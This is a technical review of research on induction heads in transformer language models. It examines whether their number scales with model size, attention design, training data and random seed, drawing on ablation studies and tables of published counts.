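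These heads are not ordinary induction heads. The codes come from a fixed set of 512 tokens, so a head could learn to recognise them without a previous-token head, which would explain how a layer 0 head can do this task. The runs may also differ less than the selected heads suggest. In one of the runs with late heads, removing the late heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, but removing the four layer 0 heads that mattered in the other run lowered it about as much, to 25.1%. The random control for this run used heads from layers 6 and 7, so it doesn't show whether removing any four layer 0 heads would have caused the same drop.

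Each of the larger models in the table comes from a single training run, so the difference between Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B could reflect their designs, training data or just random seeds. Once the heads have formed, they seem to stay in place. When Karpathy's GPT-2 continued training on a different collection of text, the same five heads in layers 7 and 8 remained above 50×. But both collections are English web text, and the second stage covered only about half a billion tokens, so a larger change in the data might still move the heads.

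## Does the number of induction heads grow with model size?

Models with more attention heads seem to have more induction heads, but the published counts are too few to show how fast the number rises. "Growth" can also mean three different things:

- The absolute number of induction heads rises.
- Their share of all heads rises.
- Each induction head becomes less specialised, so a model needs more of them for the same work.

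The number of induction heads can grow with model size while their share of all attention heads falls. If one model has 3 induction heads out of 100 and a larger one has 10 out of 1,000, the number more than triples, but the share drops from 3% to 1%.

### Parameters and heads

Parameter count is a poor measure of model size for any of these questions, because a larger model can have fewer attention heads. Pythia-1B, for example, has fewer than Pythia-410M. Parameter count is also ambiguous for OLMoE, which could be plotted at its full 7 billion parameters or at the 1 billion it uses for each token.

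Even where the number of attention heads increases with parameters, it increases more slowly. In all but the largest of Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models, the residual stream's width is 128 times the number of layers, and each head is 64 wide. A model with L layers therefore has 2L heads per layer, or 2L² in total. Its parameters grow roughly as L³, because each of the L layers has about 12 × (128L)² matrix entries. Heads therefore grow roughly as the two-thirds power of parameters. From the 4-layer to the 24-layer model, parameters rise about 208-fold, from 13 million to 2.7 billion, while heads rise 36-fold, from 32 to 1,152. The 40-layer model has heads twice as wide, so it has 1,600, half as many as it would have with 64-wide heads.

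(In a footnote on the cost of ablation, Olsson and colleagues assume that heads grow as the cube root of parameters. That would hold if every model had the same number of heads per layer, but theirs range from 8 to 48.)

If exactly 3% of the heads in each of these models were induction heads, the 4-layer model would have 1 and the 24-layer model would have about 35. Plotted against parameters, the count would appear to grow slowly, although the share never changed. A fair test has to compare the number of induction heads with the total number of heads.

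### The claim of sublinear growth

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu compares the number of induction heads in five models. He concludes that the induction circuit stays at 3 to 11 heads and grows sublinearly, meaning that doubling the total number of heads less than doubles the number of induction heads. The table lists his counts by total number of heads, along with the counts that two simple rules would predict, calculated from his figures. One rule gives every model the same number of induction heads (the average, 5.2), and the other gives every model the same share (2.2%, or 26 of the 1,168 heads across all five models).

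| Model | Total heads | Induction heads | Prediction from a fixed number | Prediction from a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Karpathy's GPT-2 (124M) | 144 | 5 (3 to 6) | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-1B | 256 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 5.2 | 8.5 |

The fixed share fits somewhat better than the fixed number. It is off by at most 2.7 heads, while the fixed number is off by almost six for Pythia-410M.

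A more direct test is to fit a power law, in which the number of induction heads grows as the total number of heads raised to some exponent. An exponent of 0 means a fixed number of induction heads, 1 means a fixed share of all heads, and anything below 1 means sublinear growth. A fit to the five models gives an exponent of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.54, so the data are compatible with both 0 and 1.

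The estimate also depends heavily on two of the models. Xu gives the count for Karpathy's GPT-2 as three, five or six in different places. With six, the exponent is 0.63, but with three it is 0.97, close to the 1 expected if induction heads were a fixed share of all heads. Leaving out Pythia-410M lowers the exponent to about −0.1, because the other four models have between three and five induction heads regardless of how many heads they have in total. Xu's table therefore doesn't show whether the number or the share of induction heads stays fixed as models grow. Its totals span only a factor of three, and the highest comes from a single model.

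The two OLMo models lower the estimate, with shares of 1.2% for OLMo-1B and 1.6% for OLMoE. They differ from the Pythia models in design and training data, so their lower shares may have nothing to do with size. Both have 256 heads, but OLMoE has about seven times as many parameters, most of them in its feed-forward layers. OLMoE has 4 induction heads and OLMo-1B has 3, which suggests that extra parameters outside the attention heads add few induction heads. With the cutoff at the noise floor, however, the counts are 70 and 12.

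### The Pythia models at several cutoffs

Comparing models from one family removes many of these differences. Xu scored three Pythia models on the same planted pairs. The table gives his counts at three cutoffs, with the share of all heads in brackets. He chose the 50× cutoff by ablation.

| Cutoff | Pythia-160M (144 heads) | Pythia-410M (384 heads) | Pythia-1B (128 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | No count | 8 (2.1%) | 2 or 3 (1.6% or 2.3%) |
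| 50× | No count | 11 (2.9%) | 3 (2.3%) |
| Noise floor (about 2×) | 26 (18.1%) | 71 (18.5%) | 33 (25.8%) |

Between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the number of induction heads falls at every cutoff, although the number of parameters more than doubles. The share of heads that are induction heads is about the same in the two models at 100× and 50×. At 50×, it is 2.9% in Pythia-410M and 2.3% in Pythia-1B, but one more induction head in Pythia-1B would raise its share to 3.1%, so the difference means little. At the noise floor, where a head needs only a slight preference for the induction target, the share is the same in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and higher in Pythia-1B. In this family, the count follows the total number of heads and does not appear to be fixed.

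Xu identified two induction heads in Pythia-160M, and removing them cut accuracy on the planted pairs from 4.7% to 0.05%. Two is a minimum, because he screened only the 30 heads with the most varied output. Counts from the top 30 can mislead about growth. They fall with model size, from five in Karpathy's GPT-2 to two in Pythia-160M and one in Pythia-410M, but Xu found 11 in Pythia-410M when he screened every head.

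### A share that the method largely fixes

Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads are specialised, meaning that they match one of six patterns, such as induction or attending to the previous token. He calls this fraction conserved, which would mean that models add specialised heads in proportion to their total. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, as with the top-2% rule, the result depends mostly on how many heads he selected. For each model, Xu ranked the heads by how varied their output was during training, selected the top 20.8% and counted how many matched one of the patterns. He selected 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in Pythia-410M. Between 81% and 93% of the selected heads matched, which is about 17% to 19% of all heads.

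Xu offers two further arguments. First, the ranking has a natural bend, after which scores level off, at 16% to 21% of heads in all three models. This is better evidence because he didn't choose the bend's position, but it shows only where the scores level off, not what the heads do. Second, the noise-floor shares for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, 18.1% and 18.5%, fall in the same band. But those shares count only heads with some preference for the induction target, while the 17% to 19% covers all six patterns. The match is probably a coincidence, since the noise-floor share is 4.7% in OLMo-1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu limits the claim to models within one family.

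### More heads or weaker heads

Pythia-410M has more induction heads than Karpathy's GPT-2, in which Xu counts six for this comparison, but they are less selective. Its best head reaches 203×, compared with 681× in GPT-2. Xu considers two possible explanations, that induction is weaker in the larger model or that it is spread across more heads.

The question came up because Xu's first ablations of Pythia-410M did not eliminate its accuracy on the planted pairs. Removing the six heads with the most varied output lowered accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%. Removing three heads chosen by their attention patterns also left some accuracy, which disappeared only when he removed all 11 heads above 50×. Xu concluded that the total induction "signal" is preserved and that more heads carry it.

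The ablations support the part of the claim about more heads. Of 2,000 sequences, the intact model got 74 right. It got 17 right without the original three heads and 2 without the eight most selective ones. Several heads beyond the original three must therefore contribute, although the last three of the 11 account for only two correct answers. Xu gives no matched random control beside these figures, so it is unclear how much removing 11 random heads from those layers would reduce accuracy.

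The two explanations are also compatible, since each head in Pythia-410M could attend less strongly to the target while more heads take part, as the selectivities show. The best head's selectivity falls from 681× in GPT-2 to 203× in Pythia-410M, but this overstates the weakening. If selectivity is attention to the target divided by the average attention to all other positions, as seems likely, the best head puts about 73% of its attention on the target in GPT-2 and about 44% in Pythia-410M.

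Xu doesn't add up the signal, so the claim that the total is preserved is untested. The published selectivities allow a rough estimate. On the same assumption about the ratio, the six GPT-2 heads' attention to the target totals between 1.5 and 4.4, where 1 is one head attending only to the target. The total for the 11 heads in Pythia-410M is between 3.1 and 4.2. The two totals could therefore be equal, or the larger model's could be more than twice as high.

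The models' behaviour doesn't fit a preserved signal either. Karpathy's GPT-2 completes 16.1% of the planted pairs correctly, over four times the rate of Pythia-410M. The two models have different training data, so size may not be the reason for the gap. Within the Pythia family, accuracy barely changes with size, at 4.7% for the 160M model, 3.7% for 410M and 4.05% for 1B.

Xu's models also differ in specialisation at similar sizes. Among those with about a billion active parameters, OLMo-1B relies on two sharply selective heads, while Pythia-1B spreads induction over six or more. If models of similar size differ this much, comparing one small model with one larger model can't show that size makes heads less specialised.

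### Scores in model series

In an appendix, Yin and Steinhardt plot the highest induction score, the average for the top 2% of heads and the average for all heads in each of their twelve models. They describe induction scores as relatively similar across model sizes, with a small increase in the maximum and a decrease in the top-2% average as size grows.

Chance alone would be expected to raise the maximum slightly, because a model with more heads has more opportunities to produce a very high score. The falling average is better evidence of how the share of induction heads changes with model size. If every model had five heads scoring 0.9 and all its other heads scored 0.1, the top 2% in GPT-2 small would be 3 heads with an average of 0.9. In GPT-2 XL it would be 24 heads, 19 of them scoring 0.1, and the average would be only 0.27. If instead 2% of the heads in each model scored 0.9, the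 average would be 0.9 in both.

The trend Yin and Steinhardt describe lies between these two cases. The decrease suggests that the share of induction heads shrinks somewhat as models grow, or that the heads get weaker. If the number of induction heads were fixed, the averages would probably fall much more steeply than "relatively similar" implies. Yin and Steinhardt show the averages only in plots that combine the model families.

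The evidence for the smallest Pythia models covers single heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained the four smallest models to find out which training texts make induction heads form. They scored heads by prefix matching on random blocks of 8 to 20 tokens, each shown twice. The baseline scores were 0.43 for the 14M model, 0.47 for 31M, 0.30 for 70M and 0.51 for 160M, with no steady trend. The scores were taken at a different training step for each model, all within the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, so they may reflect how far each head had developed by then.

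The full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues are the longest series, with a thousandfold range in parameters and a fiftyfold range in heads. Their plots give no totals, so they show only that induction heads form at every size. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much context helps each model, as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference is about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) for all models with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues point out that large models already predict the early tokens better. The same improvement is probably harder to achieve from that lower starting error, so larger models may need more heads or other mechanisms to achieve it.

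### Models above one billion parameters

The two rules predict very different numbers of induction heads for models with thousands of heads. The table applies the fixed number and the fixed share from Xu's five models to three larger models.

| Model | Total heads | Prediction from a fixed number | Prediction from a fixed share | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 5 | 23 | About 31 |
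| InternLM2-20B | 2,304 | 5 | 51 | Heatmap only |
| OPT-66B | 4,608 | 5 | 103 | Heatmap only |

The count for Llama-3-8B is the strongest evidence against a fixed number. Crosbie and Shutova found about three times as many heads there as Xu found in Pythia-410M, even though their cutoff of 0.3 is probably stricter than Xu's 50×, which seems to require only about 0.16 of a head's attention. The comparison is imperfect because Crosbie and Shutova's repeated blocks make induction easier than a single planted pair does. But if the number were fixed at about five, the difference in input would have to explain a sixfold difference in the count.

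The surveys covered here give no total for any model of 20 billion parameters or more. The "small subset" of high-scoring heads that Bansal and colleagues found in OPT-66B could be 5 or 103 heads out of 4,608. Counting the heads above a few fixed scores in that model would distinguish the two rules better than all five of Xu's counts together.

### What a proper test needs

A proper test needs one family of models, one score, one input and several cutoffs. Using a single family keeps the design constant, which matters because *Architecture, Not Scale* found induction concentrated in fewer heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. GPT-2 is the most convenient family. All four sizes have heads of the same width, and the total rises at every step:

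| Model | Total heads | Induction heads at a fixed share of 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 9 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 27 |

If the number of induction heads were fixed, all four models would have the same count. The difference at GPT-2 XL is large enough that it would remain even if the count for the smallest model were off by two or three heads.

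Comparing models in the Pythia series can separate the effect of parameter count from that of head count. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 384 heads in 24 layers, but the heads of the 1.4B model are twice as wide. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 1,024 heads in 32 layers. The two models in each pair should have similar numbers of induction heads if that number depends on the total number of heads, while the larger model should have more if it depends on the number of parameters.

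The input should be the same for every model, with blocks of several lengths that all fit GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. A claim that the share is constant should hold at several cutoffs, such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Recording the scores of the counted heads as well would show whether they become less specialised, and all of these checks take little compute.

Each model also has to be trained several times, which takes more compute, because one copy doesn't show how much the count varies by chance. Early observations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this variation may matter more in larger models. When they changed the training data of Pythia-14M, its induction heads became stronger or weaker but kept their role. In Pythia-160M, one head's induction score fell by 0.26, and other heads seemed to take over its role. In a model with only three induction heads, one such change affects a third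 of the count.

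## What besides size changes the count?

By Xu's count, Pythia-410M has 11 induction heads and OLMo-1B has three. Pythia-410M has only 1.5 times as many heads in total, so something besides the number of heads probably contributes to the gap. The two models also differ in layer design, training text and random starting weights. Most published comparisons vary several of these at once.

### Heads that share keys and values

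In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own query, key and value at every position. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this memory use by having several heads share one set of keys and values. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters has 28 heads per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values, so 7 heads share each set. A model built on Llama-3-8B has 32 heads and 8 sets. Grouped-query attention has become "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), but GPT-2 and Pythia, which supply most of the published counts, use standard multi-head attention.

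Each head in a group still has its own query and therefore its own attention weights, so a tester can compute a prefix-matching score for each of the 28 heads in a layer, as in GPT-2.

Sharing could plausibly raise or lower the number of high-scoring heads. It could raise the number because an induction head needs keys that encode the preceding token, and once one head in a group has such keys, the other six have them too. Each head then needs only a query that encodes the current token, so several heads in the group could easily become induction heads.

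But a second induction head in the same group adds almost nothing. Suppose two heads have identical attention weights aᵢⱼ and read the same values vⱼ, and their output matrices are W₁ and W₂. Their combined output is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W₁ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W₂ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ (W₁ + W₂)

which a single head with the output matrix W₁ + W₂ could produce alone. In standard attention, the two heads could read different values and so carry more information between them. The shared keys also have to serve every other head in the group, including heads that look for something else, which leaves less room for encoding the preceding token.

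The only count for a grouped-query model at a fixed score suggests that the two effects roughly cancel. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. Xu found similar shares in Pythia-410M (2.9%) and Pythia-1B (2.3%), whose heads don't share keys, but he used a selectivity cutoff, so the results can't be compared exactly.

### Three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models

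Sohan Venkatesh reached a different conclusion in *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026). He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. His 200 test sequences are random tokens that include a pair A B and end with a second A, much like Xu's planted pairs. He measured each model's loss (its prediction error) on B, then switched off heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its ability to copy.

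The advantage in the table is the loss of a random guess minus the model's loss, in nats. The total number of heads or sets is the number of layers times the number per layer.

| Model | Heads | Sets of keys and values | Advantage over a random guess | Best head's score | Removals for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | −7.7 | 0.67 | Over 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 5.8 | 0.88 | 22 |
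| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 0.77 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 6.5 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 7.4 | 0.97 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 6.3 | 0.87 | 6 |

Qwen2.5-7B needs 6 removals, while Pythia-1.4B, a fifth of its size, needs 22. Venkatesh found the same contrast on two other tasks, recalling facts and working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. His heatmaps of induction scores differ in the same way, and the high scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B cluster around layers 14 to 20 of 28. He does not report how many heads score above any cutoff.

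Venkatesh attributes the difference to shared keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set, so removing one set disrupts all seven. He argues that standard attention has no such bottleneck. He considers sharing the simplest explanation, but notes that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

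### What one removal takes away

The explanation also complicates the comparison, because one removal may switch off one head in Pythia and a whole group in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh writes in an appendix that switching off one set of keys and values switches off every head that uses it. This pattern appears in his results for the sentences with two names, where the five most important heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all belong to the same group of six. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also share a group.

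If he removed heads the same way in the induction test, the removal counts are in different units. The low and high ends of the Qwen2.5 range below are the cases where every removal hit the same group and where each hit a different one.

| Model | Removals | Heads switched off | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 22 | 6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 28 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 7 to 14 | 2% to 4% |
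| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 to 36 | 2% to 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 7 to 42 | 1% to 5% |

At the upper end, Qwen2.5-1.5B loses more heads than Pythia-1.4B before its copying breaks down. A fairer test would switch off one head's output at a time in both families. This is possible because heads in a group still have separate outputs.

The number of removals also depends on how the tester measures damage. Xu removed eight heads from Pythia-410M, which has the same 24 layers of 16 heads as Pythia-1.4B, and eliminated 97% of its correct predictions. Venkatesh needed 22 removals for 80% damage in Pythia-1.4B. Xu counted a prediction as correct only if B was the model's first choice, which a small drop in probability can change. Venkatesh measured the loss, which can stay well below that of a random guess even when B is no longer the first choice. Pythia's copying therefore looks concentrated in a few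 heads by Xu's measure but dispersed by Venkatesh's, so the contrast with Qwen2.5 needs confirming with both.

Neither measure gives the number of induction heads. A model could have 30 high-scoring heads and lose its ability to copy after two are removed, if the other 28 contributed little or depended on the same previous-token head.

### Does Pythia-160M have induction heads?

Venkatesh concludes that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, because removing up to 20 heads did no meaningful damage. But Xu found two induction heads in this model, L8H2 and L5H0, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's correct predictions.

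The two results are compatible if the model copies only occasionally. The intact model got 94 of Xu's 2,000 sequences right, far more than chance would produce with random tokens, so it does copy. But a model that copies in one sequence out of twenty and gives B almost no probability in the rest has a very high average loss. Pythia-160M's loss is 7.7 nats worse than a random guess, so it typically gives B about two thousand times less probability than the guess would. Because the model has no advantage over a random guess to lose, the 80% threshold has no clear meaning, and the entry "over 20" doesn't show how widely the model spreads its copying.

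Venkatesh's attention heatmap for Pythia-160M has one dominant head, in layer 8, which agrees with Xu's finding of L8H2. The best head's score in Venkatesh's table, 0.67, is probably the share of this head's attention that goes to B. (Venkatesh defines the column as the damage from removing the head, but no removal did any damage in this model.) A share that high would make it an induction head at any of the usual cutoffs. Pythia-160M therefore seems to have at least one working induction head but to be poor at turning its output into a prediction, although Xu gives no random control for his two removals in this model.

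### One compressed vector for a whole layer

Heads share more under latent attention than under grouped-query attention. The layer compresses the vector at each position into a shorter one, and each head uses its own matrices to compute its value and most of its key from the shorter vector. The small remaining part of the key, which encodes position, comes from the original vector. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced this design in its V2 model.

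*Through the Bottleneck* (July 2026) studies this design in a model with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of 8 heads, where the compression reduces each vector from 512 numbers to 128. The researchers trained the model on web text, code and mathematics, then on simple children's stories. They scored all 192 heads on 50 passages from such stories, each 64 tokens long, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12, with scores from 0.19 to 0.25.

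The study gives no cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.3 would give a count of zero. The low scores may come from the input, since ordinary stories contain fewer unambiguous matches than a repeated random block. The five heads still stand out, because no other layer has comparable scores. They make up 2.6% of the model's heads, about the same share as in models with standard attention.

The researchers suggest that the shared vector causes induction heads to cluster in one layer. Once the short vector in layer 12 encodes the preceding token, all eight heads in that layer can use it. Grouped keys might produce more induction heads for the same reason. Five of the eight heads in layer 12 became induction heads. But standard models can show the same clustering. Four of the five induction heads in Karpathy's GPT-2 are in layer 8, and Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in the last layer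 of their small attention-only models. The researchers acknowledge that they trained only one model and had no standard model of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare it with.

### A separate module for copying

The best-controlled comparison of designs is in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), by Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University. They trained pairs of models on the same data with the same settings, and one model in each pair had an additional copying module after the last layer. The module computes a query from the final vector at the current position and keys from the final vectors at earlier positions, and turns the matches into a probability for each earlier position. Positions that hold the same token add up. The model then mixes this distribution with its ordinary prediction:

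p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy

Here λ, which the model computes anew for each token, is the weight it gives to copying.

With a cutoff of 0.3, Godey and Artzi's 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module have only 4 induction heads, one of which usually does most of the induction, while the ordinary versions have 13 to 15. These counts come from showing the models a block of 64 random tokens twice. The models follow the training recipe of SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face with 24 layers of 32 heads. If they also keep its layout, 13 to 15 heads are just under 2% of their 768 heads.

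This is strong evidence that design can change the count independently of size and training data, since the two models in each pair have the same total number of heads. The likely reason is that induction heads help a model mainly by improving its predictions of repeated text, so training strengthens the heads less if another component already makes these predictions. Godey and Artzi found a drop of about ten heads whether models used full attention, attention limited to the last 256 tokens, or a mixture of the two. The limit doesn't matter at a distance of 64 tokens.

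When they lengthened the sequence to 2,048 tokens, the ordinary Pythia-160M with full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 of a uniform guess. It has over a dozen induction heads at the shorter length, so a loss worse than chance on one input doesn't show that a model lacks induction heads.

### Repetition in the training data

Token pairs that recur within a text promote induction heads, because a model can learn to predict the repeats by copying. Duplicate documents in the training set have the opposite effect, because the model can memorise them instead.

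In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size, and it disproportionately damaged induction heads and the model's copying ability. They suspect that memorising the repeated part uses up capacity that the model would otherwise use for general rules. The induction heads became weaker, and a weaker head can fall below a cutoff, but this result doesn't give the number that did.

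The most detailed study of repetition within texts is by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Most of their models have two layers of 8 heads and 50 million parameters. They tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head during training, and first varied how much text the model sees at each update. Induction heads appear after about

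N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens, where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the length of each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens, and with 512 sequences about 407 million. The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not improve it significantly. Released models train on hundreds of billions of tokens, so the starting point alone is unlikely to explain why their final counts differ.

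Two settings did affect the heads' final strength. Models that saw at most 16 tokens at a time never formed induction heads. Models trained with more sequences per update ended with weaker ones, possibly because they had fewer updates. Every model trained on one billion tokens, which takes about 1,900 updates with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens and about 61,000 with 16 sequences.

Aoyama and colleagues then controlled the repetition itself, using artificial text that follows the word-pair statistics of English web pages. They varied two quantities:

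- Frequency: the share of tokens A that have already occurred in the same sequence with some B after them.
- Reliability: the share of these cases in which B follows again.

Researchers trained 60 models on different combinations of frequency and reliability. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed if the reliability was at least 0.3. With a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as the reverse, but only the first combination led to induction heads. This makes sense because when B rarely follows A again, copying B usually gives the wrong answer.

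A fitted curve describes where the best head's predicted score reaches 0.5:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 0.1, the curve requires a reliability of 0.37, and at 0.01 it requires 0.89.

Repetition isn't always enough to produce induction heads. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from tables of which token follows which. When the next token didn't depend on the current one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and the tokens also fell into categories with similar successors.

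These experiments show which data produce induction heads, but the results cover only the best head in each model. Text with more reliable repetition, such as code, might produce more induction heads or just stronger ones.

### Changing the data of an existing model

Karpathy's GPT-2 kept the same five induction heads when its training moved from FineWeb to another web collection, OpenWebText. No new head passed Xu's 50× cutoff, the selectivity of the original five barely changed, and the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token stayed at 20.1%. The induction heads had formed long before the switch, so this shows only that existing heads persist through a mild change of data. A model trained on OpenWebText from the start might have a different number.

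Chen and colleagues intervened earlier in training and saw larger effects. In Pythia-14M, changing the training data altered the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, some heads weakened and others seemed to take over from them, so a change of data could replace several induction heads without changing the count.

### Retrained copies of one model

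Two models with the same design and training data can still differ, because training starts from random weights. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change the function the model computes, so chance decides which of them becomes an induction head.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examines a small two-layer model and three copies retrained from different random seeds. Two of the four models have one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two have two of each. The induction heads in the retrained copies are all in the second layer, at head 0 in one copy, head 6 in another, and heads 1 and 3 in the third. The random seed alone can therefore double the count in a model this small. The numbers of previous-token heads and induction heads match in every model, but four models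 are too few to show that the two are linked.

An early advantage may determine which heads become induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measured the induction strength of all eight heads in the second layer of a small model, across five random seeds, and how quickly the model learned its task when trained with only one of them. The heads that learned faster alone tended to be the stronger induction heads in the full model, but this correlation was weaker than the others the paper measured. Strength varied gradually across the 40 heads, so a count would depend on the cutoff here too.

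Xu picked out four to six specialised heads, out of 128, in each of six copies of a 51-million-parameter model, and the sets overlapped only slightly. This suggests that the number of specialised heads varies less between copies than which heads they are. However, these are not ordinary induction heads, and his selection missed some heads that mattered.

The timing of induction heads seems to vary least. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of sequence length and sequences per update, using three seeds for each combination, and the heads appeared at nearly the same point in training whichever seed they used.

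No one has yet published a measurement of how much the count varies by chance in the models that surveys use most, but for Pythia this would take no new training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used nine further copies of Pythia-14M trained with different random seeds, and other Pythia sizes have such copies too. They looked for heads that help the model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and found that the pattern of specialisation varied between seeds. Anyone could score the same copies on a repeated random sequence and count the induction heads in each.

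## Do the heads with high scores do the copying?

The heads with the highest prefix-matching scores do much of a model's literal copying. When researchers switch them off, models get much worse at repeating random tokens and at recognising patterns in a prompt. The scores predict a head's role in ordinary text less well. Some high-scoring heads hardly matter for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Heads that copy whole words, or match words by sound or meaning, can score low on random tokens.

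### Copying heads that OPT-66B can spare

OPT-66B has many more heads that score high on copying than on prefix matching. To find out which heads the model needs, Bansal and colleagues estimated each head's importance for 14 language tasks. Switching off thousands of heads one at a time would have taken too much compute, so they used gradients, which show how much the model's error would change if a head's output changed slightly. A head's importance is

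E |Aᵀ ∂L/∂A|

where A is the head's output, L is the model's loss on the correct answer, and E is the average over a task's examples.

Removing heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important, hardly changed average accuracy until about 70% of the heads were gone. The model's total copying score started falling with the first 10%, which means that many of the heads least important for these tasks can copy.

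The prefix-matching total falls steeply only after about 40% of heads are removed, so induction heads overlap only partly with the important heads. Between 40% and 70%, the model loses a good deal of its prefix matching without getting worse at the tasks. Some of that loss may come from the many heads with low scores, because the total includes every head. Bansal and colleagues also removed heads in a different order for each result, using each task's own ranking for accuracy and the average ranking over all tasks for the score totals.

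Most of the important heads can't be induction heads either. Pruning OPT-66B leaves 30% of its heads, or about 1,380. If it had the same share of heads scoring above 0.3 as Llama-3-8B, only about 140 of its heads would score that high.

### Switching off the top 1% and 3%

Gradients only estimate what a model would lose without certain heads. Crosbie and Shutova measured the loss directly by switching off the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced each head's output with its average over 500 long samples of English text and compared the result with a matched-random control.

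Their main tasks depend little on knowledge from training. The prompt shows labelled examples, and the model has to label a new one. In the repetition task, the label is "Foo" if four letters repeat a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they are random. The recursion task uses a letter followed by three copies of another (V D D D), and the centre-embedding task uses five letters that read the same in both directions (X B V B X). In the word-pair task, the model has to tell fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

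| Model | Task | Intact | Top 1% off | Random 1% off | Top 3% off | Random 3% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
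| InternLM2-20B | Recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | Centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten heads lowers accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points, and removing about 31 brings accuracy on the letter tasks close to guessing. The control lowers it by at most 11.6 points in the table. In InternLM2-20B, removing the first 23 heads causes nearly all of the drop on most of these tasks, and removing the next 46 adds little. But on the four-label version of the word-pair task, with 20 examples in the prompt, removing the first 23 lowers accuracy only from 77.3% to 67.9%, and removing all 69 lowers it to 41.3%. The number of heads that seem to matter therefore depends on the task as well as on the model.

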